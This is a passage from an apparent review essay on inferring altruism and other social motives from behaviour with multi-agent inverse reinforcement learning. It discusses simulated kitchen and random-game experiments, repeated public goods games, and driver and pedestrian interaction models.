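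Nearly selfish chefs are also easier to learn from, since their effective rewards are almost the same as their intrinsic rewards. An obvious comparison would be PORP with every altruism level fixed at zero. If that version did as well, the kitchen results would show that observing several pairs helps, but not that the observer has to infer altruism. The random games included strongly altruistic and strongly hostile agents, but Villin and Dimitrakakis didn't build partners for them. Nobody has yet shown that an observer can watch such agents and then build a good partner from their inferred rewards.

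The kitchen is a harder test of learning from one group because rewards are rare there. In most states, all five actions are worth 0 to a chef, so the bounds prevent the observer from lowering the rewards but not from raising them. PORP's error in intrinsic rewards was 14 times as large with one pair as with three. Running DRP there would have shown whether its success with one group depends on the random games' rewards, but it took too much computation.

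### Which comparisons are fair

The clearest evidence is for the benefit of observing several groups. With the same total number of demonstrations, running PORP on several groups instead of one cut the altruism error in the random games by a factor of 15 and the error in the remaining chef's value by a factor of 13. The benefit for DRP was small.

The evidence that the new methods are better than the older ones is weaker. Villin and Dimitrakakis added the altruism formula to MAMQL and MA-AIRL and gave them the true $\beta$, but did not extend them to several groups, so a fair comparison uses the one-group results. In the random games, DRP and PORP with the stability gap were still clearly ahead, but PORP with the imitation gap did worse than MAMQL. In the kitchen, PORP and MAMQL had almost the same altruism error. PORP was better on intrinsic rewards and on the chef's value, while MAMQL's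 partner behaved more like the ideal one. Most of PORP's lead in the kitchen came from seeing more pairs, and MAMQL might also have improved if it had learned a single set of intrinsic rewards from all three pairs.

The experiments can't establish Villin and Dimitrakakis's conclusion that PORP outperforms methods that make assumptions about behaviour, because PORP itself favours rewards that put the agents near a QRE, and all the demonstrations came from an exact QRE. DRP, which assumes a QRE, was only slightly worse than PORP with several groups and much better with one.

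### When the agents don't fit the model

Real people would differ from the simulated agents in ways these tests don't cover. The simulated agents knew each other's rewards, treated all partners alike and made exactly the kind of errors the methods assume. Haynam and colleagues likewise used only simulated experts for MAMQL, and warn that people may have biases that a Boltzmann policy can't capture.

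*AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests how much such a mismatch can hurt performance. It trained AI assistants for a building task with eight different models of a human builder, then tested every assistant with every model. Assistants trained with rational or nearly rational builders did worst overall. The best had trained with models that combine planning with imitation of people. The builders were all simulated, but unlike the altruism experiments, these tests included builders that the assistants had not trained with.

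People can also divide the work in ways that are easy to misread. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which people working with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the pair's overall performance. An observer might conclude that these people enjoy delivering, like the first chef in the simulated kitchen, but they might have been adapting to what the AI did.

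The amount of data would be a problem too. If each demonstration in the kitchen experiment had the usual 1,000 steps, the total was a million steps, which would take two people 278 hours at one move per second. The methods also received the exact transition probabilities. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* showed that its method can work with transitions estimated from data, but only in zero-sum games.

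### Later work

No independent replication of the altruism results appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest later study is by Zhang and colleagues, whose method, MA-UITD, learns from recordings alone, without a table of transition probabilities or any new play, and can handle continuous movement. This removes some of the practical limits of PORP and DRP. But MA-UITD has no altruism level, and Zhang and colleagues claim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the true rewards.

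They also retested the two older methods, MAMQL and MA-AIRL. In Gems, MAMQL earned an average of 2.59 per agent and MA-AIRL 0.52, compared with 3.58 for the demonstrators. In a game where two agents have to cover two landmarks, MA-AIRL did better than MAMQL. Its return was −22.1, close to the demonstrators' −21.6, while MAMQL's was −28.1. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on the game, and their poor results in Villin and Dimitrakakis's random games may not carry over to other games.

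Zhang and colleagues then applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice that had to reach the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The inferred rewards suggested that leaders cared mainly about where they were, while followers cared more about being close to their partner. A follower could stay close out of concern for the leader, but a selfish follower would also stay close, because it gets its reward only if both arrive. To tell these motives apart, the experimenters could pair the follower with a leader that gets nothing when they arrive together.

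## What has been found when the data come from people in repeated or natural settings?

People who meet repeatedly can repay each other, retaliate and change their minds, all of which one-shot public goods experiments are designed to rule out. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to repeated public goods games, using 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants pooled from earlier experiments. The games lasted 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round participants saw the average contribution of the others in their group.

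### Six types of player

Their method has two stages:

1. They cluster players whose contributions follow a similar course. They compare players by *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses the time axis until similar shapes line up. Someone who abruptly stops contributing in round 3 can then join the same cluster as someone who does so in round 7.
2. They infer rewards for each cluster with *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*. This assumes that a player has several *intentions*, each with its own reward function, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. The method estimates how likely each intention was in each round.

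The state is the others' average contribution in the previous round, and the action is the player's own contribution. Each is sorted into five bins, so an intention is a table of 25 rewards. The method treats each player as a single agent and the rest of the group as the environment. It has no altruism level, so a high reward for contributing could come from concern for others or from something else.

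In the ten-round games, Hausladen and colleagues found six clusters:

- **Free riders** contributed almost nothing throughout.
- **Consistent cooperators** contributed a lot, in groups where others did too.
- **Unconditional cooperators** contributed a lot even when others didn't.
- **Threshold switchers** started near the maximum, then stopped abruptly and for good.
- **Farsighted free riders** started high and declined, mostly towards the end.
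- **Switchers** went back and forth, often from one round to the next.

Earlier classifications left between 18.5 and 32 per cent of players in a residual category such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues argue that many of these people are switchers, who make up 21.4 per cent of their own participants. They recommend patience with switchers, because one who stops contributing will often start again.

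The number of switchers is uncertain because it counts everyone in the clusters that pass three thresholds, and in the ten-round games the switchers' cluster was the least coherent of the six. The share of switchers fell from 41 per cent in 7-round games to zero in 30-round games, which might mean that people switch less as they gain experience. But the 7-round games had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while most of the longer games had groups of three to five, so group size could also explain part of the drop.

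### What a fixed altruism level would make of a switcher

Suppose four people play with ten tokens each, and a contributed token pays 0.4 to everyone. At altruism level $\lambda$, the advantage of contributing a token is $0.4 - 1 + 0.4\lambda$, or $0.4\lambda - 0.6$. A switcher contributes all ten tokens in half of the rounds and none in the rest.

If an observer fits a single $\lambda$ with logit errors, the best fit makes the advantage zero, which gives $\lambda = 1.5$. Setting $\beta = 0$ fits equally well with any $\lambda$. The switcher therefore appears either very kind or completely random. Both versions predict that the switcher is as likely to contribute five tokens as ten or none, although the switcher never contributes five. A model that alternates between altruism levels of 0.5 and 2.5 would fit the real pattern much better. With $\beta = 2$, it would predict contributions of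 nine or ten tokens in 80 per cent of the generous rounds, and one or none in 80 per cent of the others.

This is evidence against a fixed $\lambda$ in the linear model, but it doesn't show that people change their intentions. If a player switches with probability one half in every round, the current intention doesn't depend on the previous one. The player's choices then always follow the same mixture,

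$$\pi(a\mid s) = \tfrac12\,\pi_1(a\mid s) + \tfrac12\,\pi_2(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies under the two intentions. This is a single fixed policy, and a single table of rewards can produce it. Perfect switchers are thus indistinguishable from people with stable, if unusual, rewards who choose noisily. The estimated switching rates were 39 to 48 per cent, which leaves little room to tell the two apart.

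The statistical evidence for a second intention is also mixed. Adding it improved predictions of held-out choices more than adding a third, fourth or fifth did, but it worsened the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Selecting a model by that criterion alone would have led to one intention.

### Reciprocity

A selfish person may cooperate because others will repay it. Suppose Ana can pay 1 to give Ben 3 in each of ten rounds, and Ben gives her 3 in the next round if she gave in this one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, giving is worth $0.9 \times 3 - 1 = 1.7$ to a selfish Ana in every round but the last, when it is worth −1. If Ben's gifts didn't depend on hers, an Ana with $\lambda = 0.9$ would have the same advantage of $0.9 \times 3 - 1 = 1.7$ in all ten rounds. At $\beta = 2$ they give at these rates:

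| Ana | Rounds 1 to 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, and Ben repays her | 97% | 12% |
| Altruism level of 0.9, and Ben's gifts don't depend on hers | 97% | 97% |

An observer who doesn't account for Ben's reactions would infer an altruism level of 0.9 from Ana's first nine rounds, even though she is selfish. To avoid this error, the observer must include in the state the history that people respond to and the number of rounds left.

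The state in Hausladen and colleagues' model includes neither the round number nor the player's own last contribution. The next state records what the others gave at the same time as the player, so it comes too early to show whether they repay the player's contribution one round later. A selfish player who stops contributing in the last round would seem to have changed intention. So would a threshold switcher who follows one constant rule, such as cooperating until somebody fails to cooperate and never again. Hausladen and colleagues compare the threshold switcher cluster to such a rule, and they note that similar contributions can come from different motives.

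Unconditional cooperators are the hardest to explain by reciprocity, because they kept contributing when others did not. They appeared only in the shorter games. They may have enjoyed contributing, or they may have misunderstood the game.

Experimenters can test for reciprocity by announcing a final round and comparing giving in that round with giving in earlier ones. A participant who still gives in the final round may be repaying her partner's past kindness, so assigning her a new partner for that round helps rule this out.

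### Altruism on the motorway

Researchers have to infer what drivers want from how they move, because drivers don't choose from a list of payoffs. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) assigned each driver a social value orientation, an angle that is zero for a selfish driver and grows with the weight on the other driver's reward. In their model, the rewards combine features of the traffic situation using weights learned from human driving, and the drivers' plans form a Nash equilibrium. They estimated the angle by predicting a path for each candidate angle and finding the angle whose path was closest to the driver's actual path.

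Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges from recordings of US Highway 101. These are the mean squared errors in predicted position, relative to the simplest model:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Selfish drivers in equilibrium | 0.947 |
| Drivers with the best constant angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Drivers whose angle the method keeps re-estimating | 0.753 |

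The paper's headline figure is a 25 per cent improvement of the last model over the first. The improvement over the model of selfish drivers in equilibrium is 20 per cent, or about 11 per cent if we take square roots to get a typical distance.

The estimated angle can change within seconds. In the paper's main example, a driver looks selfish when refusing to make room for another car, prosocial three seconds later when dropping back, and selfish again when closing the gap after the other car has merged. An angle that changes like this describes what the driver is doing rather than a lasting trait, although MIT CSAIL's announcement of the work, *Predicting people's driving personalities*, linked it to people's general tendency to be collaborative or competitive. The angle can still help predict the next few seconds, because a driver who has started to drop back will probably continue.

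Drivers who were merging also appeared more competitive than the others. The difference could be real, or it could come from an error in the learned reward. A merging driver is running out of lane, so waiting is worse for them than for other drivers. If the learned reward understates this, the estimated angle can come out too competitive.

Another problem is that the "selfish" rewards are also learned from human driving. If most drivers leave gaps out of courtesy, the learned rewards may include a selfish preference for gaps. An angle of zero would then mean average courtesy rather than none.

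### Courtesy or caution?

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, measured concern for others by the inconvenience a driver causes. Their driver minimises

$$C = C^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\big(0,\; C^{\text{other}} - C^{\text{alt}}\big),$$

where $C^{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's cost and $C^{\text{alt}}$ is what that cost would have been in a better situation, for example if the first car had not been there. Unlike an altruistic agent in the linear model, a courteous driver gains nothing by making someone better off than in that alternative. Sun and colleagues don't solve for an equilibrium. The courteous driver predicts the other's best response and plans around it.

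The model was fitted to 100 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California and tested on another 53. The predicted paths were closer to the real ones with the courtesy term than without it, although the paper shows the improvement only in graphs. The fitted weight on courtesy, $\lambda_c$, was about 99,000, on a scale where the weight on reaching the target lane is 1. This can't be read as a level of altruism in any ordinary sense, and it probably reflects the units of the features. Adding the courtesy term also cut the weight on keeping to the speed limit by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration by a similar factor, so the weights depend heavily on which other terms are in the model.

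A selfish driver also has a reason not to cut in closely, because the car behind might hit them. Sun and colleagues' selfish model includes the distance to nearby cars, but not how hard the car behind has to brake. The courtesy term may therefore partly reflect the driver's concern for their own safety.

The same ambiguity affects *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025), which infers each driver's angle with a Bayesian method and uses it to predict paths. Its "social" reward is for keeping a safe distance and changing lanes considerately, not for the other driver's reward, so a cautious but selfish driver would score well on it. They report that re-estimating the angle improved predictions on two motorway datasets, but a measure of caution could also improve them.

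### Interaction without altruism

Other studies improved predictions by modelling how people react to each other, without modelling any concern for others. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) used an equilibrium like the logit QRE, but without an entropy bonus for future steps. Each driver's cost is a weighted sum of nine features covering progress, comfort and safety.

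On 87 merges at a Chinese motorway entrance, this model predicted positions much better than a single-agent method that treated other cars as obstacles, and about as well as a simple car-following formula fitted to the same data. Mehr and colleagues mention no held-out merges. The model was the least accurate of the three at reproducing the average distance between the merging car and the one behind, where courtesy towards a merging driver ought to show. It gave 8.7 metres, while the true average was 7.4.

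In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) learned a separate cost function for each pedestrian, based on distances to others, deviations from a path and changes of movement. They used a game solver to predict how people would walk. At a busy campus crossing, their predictions were more than twice as good as those of single-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which does not model interaction. Each walker in their model follows only their own costs, so the comparison does not test whether altruistic rewards predict behavior better than selfish ones.

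Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that some driving studies used a game-theoretic model to make predictions but inferred the rewards as if other road users never reacted. Their method also accounts for these reactions when inferring rewards, and it recovered the true rewards in two-agent simulations.

The most direct test of selfishness against cooperation comes from Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They fitted ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. In their main model, each driver minimises their own cost, which includes terms for keeping a gap and avoiding conflicts, and the drivers' plans form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In cross-validation,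 this model's position error was 0.32 metres smaller than when drivers were modelled as cooperating, and 0.33 metres smaller than when they were modelled as planning independently. Both improvements are roughly 4 per cent, given an error of 7.42 metres on held-out vehicles.

A population of mildly considerate drivers could fit both results. Schwarting and colleagues let the angle differ between drivers and from moment to moment, while Khakpour and colleagues compared selfishness with full cooperation for everyone.

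Khakpour and colleagues also show that good predictions can reveal little about motives. Their data did not identify the weight that drivers put on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, because very different values fitted the recordings about equally well. The choice of value mattered in simulations of tighter conflicts, 43 per cent of which ended in a collision. To make every outcome safe, the researchers had to change both this weight and the steering weight and increase the penalty for contact.

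None of these improvements shows that a method has identified altruism, because an adjustable angle or courtesy term can help a model fit drivers who differ for any reason. A kind driver and a selfish one who dislikes close gaps can follow the same path, just as the four versions of Ana pass equally many tomatoes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what the other driver stands to gain without changing what the first driver gives up or risks. In a driving simulator, they could pay the other driver for arriving early in only some trials, tell the participant which trials those are, and program the other car to drive identically in all of them.

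### Beliefs

People act on what they expect others to do, and an observer usually can't see those expectations. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses payoffs for a pedestrian and a driver that the researchers chose rather than inferred. The pedestrian gets 100 for crossing first, 50 for letting the car go first and −150 for a collision. The driver gets 100 for going first, 50 for going second and −100 for a collision.

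Suppose the pedestrian believes that stepping out will cause a collision with probability $q$ and otherwise let them cross first. A selfish pedestrian waits if $50 > 100(1-q) - 150q$, which means that $q$ is above 20 per cent. With an altruism level of $\lambda$ towards the driver, the pedestrian waits if

$$q > \frac{1-\lambda}{5+3\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold is 7.7 per cent. A selfish pedestrian who puts the risk at 20 per cent and a kind one who puts it at 7.7 per cent are therefore both undecided, and under the logit model each would wait half the time. If the observer assumes that pedestrians know the true risk, one who overestimates it will seem kinder than they are, and one who underestimates it will seem more selfish.

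The economist Charles Manski has argued that researchers can't separate preferences from expectations using choices alone. One solution is to ask people what they expect, as Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest did in experiments published in 2008. Researchers who include these stated beliefs in the model don't have to assume that people's expectations are correct, although people may report them inaccurately.

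Another solution is the *strategy method*, in which participants say how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, so their beliefs about what the others will do are irrelevant. Hausladen and colleagues cite a review of such experiments in which 61.3 per cent of people were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depended on the others', and 19.2 per cent were free riders. In an ordinary game, a conditional cooperator who expects little from others will contribute little and may look selfish.

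These answers are also a problem for models with a fixed altruism level, like Villin and Dimitrakakis's. Others' contributions cancel out of the choice in a linear public goods game, so an agent with a fixed $\lambda$ and money as its intrinsic reward should give the same answer whatever the others contribute, but most people don't. Critics of the strategy method reply that confused participants may also follow the others' contributions, so the figures may overstate how many people prefer to do so.

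### Not knowing what others want

A kind person can only help effectively if they know what others want. Suppose Ana is driving and has an altruism level of 0.5. Slowing down costs her 0.5 and opens a gap, which is worth 3 to a driver who wants to merge ahead of her and nothing to one who would rather merge behind. At $\beta = 2$ she slows down at these rates:

| What Ana knows | Driver wants to merge ahead | Driver wants to merge behind |
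|---|---|---|
| She knows what the driver wants | 88% | 27% |
| She thinks both are equally likely | 62% | 62% |

If Ana doesn't know what the other driver wants, she acts on the average benefit of 1.5, so giving way is worth $0.5 \times 1.5 - 0.5 = 0.25$ to her in both cases. An observer who knows what each driver wants, and assumes that Ana does too, will see that her behaviour doesn't depend on what they want and conclude that she has an altruism level of zero and likes slowing down. Comparing partners with different wants normally helps to reveal altruism, but here it leads the observer to miss Ana's.

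*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) models drivers who put a weight on an averaged reward for the vehicles around them, because they don't know the other drivers' actual intentions. Drivers may also notice others too late to help. Khakpour and colleagues found that allowing for a delay in perception significantly improved the fit. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) argues that limits on perception and movement shape how road users adapt to each other.

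In an experiment, researchers can have participants make the same choices before and after being told what their partners stand to gain, and can check that they have understood. If Ana treats the two drivers differently once she knows what they want, she earlier treated them alike because she lacked that information, rather than because she didn't care.
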